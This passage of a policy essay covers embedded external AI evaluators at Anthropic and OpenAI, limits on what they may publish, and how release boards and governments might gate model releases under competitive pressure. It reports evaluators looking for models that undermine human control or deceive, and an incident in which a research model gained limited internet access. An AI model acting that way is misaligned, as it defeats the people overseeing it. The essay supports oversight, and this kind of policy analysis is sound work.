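A release board needs information that the developer might prefer to keep private. Two companies began giving outsiders more of this information in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools.

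The publication terms have also improved. Anthropic could veto the whole report in an earlier, more limited review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions to that report. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them.

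OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception.

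Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo may also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The table compares the main conditions.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
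| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only staff use |

Critics told NPR that OpenAI's program falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agrees that the program falls short of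 Altman's promise but welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, because attackers could use it before the company fixes it. But the delay would be a problem if the finding were a reason to stop a model's imminent release.

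Transluce's restriction on internal models is more serious for a staged grant. The second stage of the sample grant concerns a model that only staff use, so under these terms the public would learn nothing about that test. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. A government could copy that arrangement by sending full reports to its release board and leaving trade secrets and dangerous details out of the public version.

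The agreements also leave the company largely in control of the evidence. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. These disclosures may embarrass the company, but they can't stop a release.

A public release board could treat missing evidence as a failed test. A developer that refused to show its training records then couldn't release the model, at least until it shared them. Even a small board with few experts would have considerable influence, because it wouldn't have to prove that a model is dangerous.

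### Would a government hold back while rivals advance?

A tough rule won't help if ministers abandon it as soon as a rival country or company announces a stronger model, but they would have little reason to do that for an ordinary grant. If the team in the sample grant fails for good after the first stage, the ministry withholds about \$40 million. The world spends \$400 billion a year on capability research, or more than that every hour. A reserved share slows progress by a similarly small amount, and choosing to fund helpful capabilities can even benefit rivals. Forethought points out that a country may be better off when its adversary also has AI that finds good agreements.

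The rules can achieve less when the recipient can easily do without the money. Losing \$40 million could end a university project but would barely affect a large AI company. A ministry has more influence when it controls something a company can't easily replace, such as a national supercomputer, secret data or permission to release a model. A release board has the most power over a central project, where a pause might delay work by months and let a rival catch up.

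The gain-of-function pause shows that a government can withhold funding for three years while laboratories abroad remain free to continue. It is weak evidence that a government would do the same for advanced AI, because no country expected gain-of-function experiments to give it a decisive economic or military advantage.

Companies have paused during a race, though only briefly. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had attributed its slower pace to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's hacking skills. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI gave no date at the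 time for restarting its largest training run. These pauses followed specific incidents and worrying evidence. A missing safety case is a less dramatic reason to stop, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make convincing safety cases for them, in which case a strict gate would mean a long pause.

Fear of rivals can also lead developers to build exceptions into a rule. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A central national project would not compete with companies at home, but it could still fear a rival country.

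Holding back may sometimes be in a country's own interest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND analysis, argues that even modest advantages in resilience to AI accidents could add up to a decisive competitive edge. This argument works better for frequent accidents that damage the country that has them than for a rare catastrophe that would harm every country. A government might still rather risk such a catastrophe itself than let a rival do so first.

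Some details would make the rules easier to keep when there is pressure to drop them. The ministry could give withheld money to the next team on its list, so that enforcing a test doesn't reduce the national research budget. It could agree in advance on what evidence would end a pause, since an open-ended pause is easier for opponents to attack. If ministers want the power to overrule a failed test, the law could require them to publish their reasons and name the official responsible.
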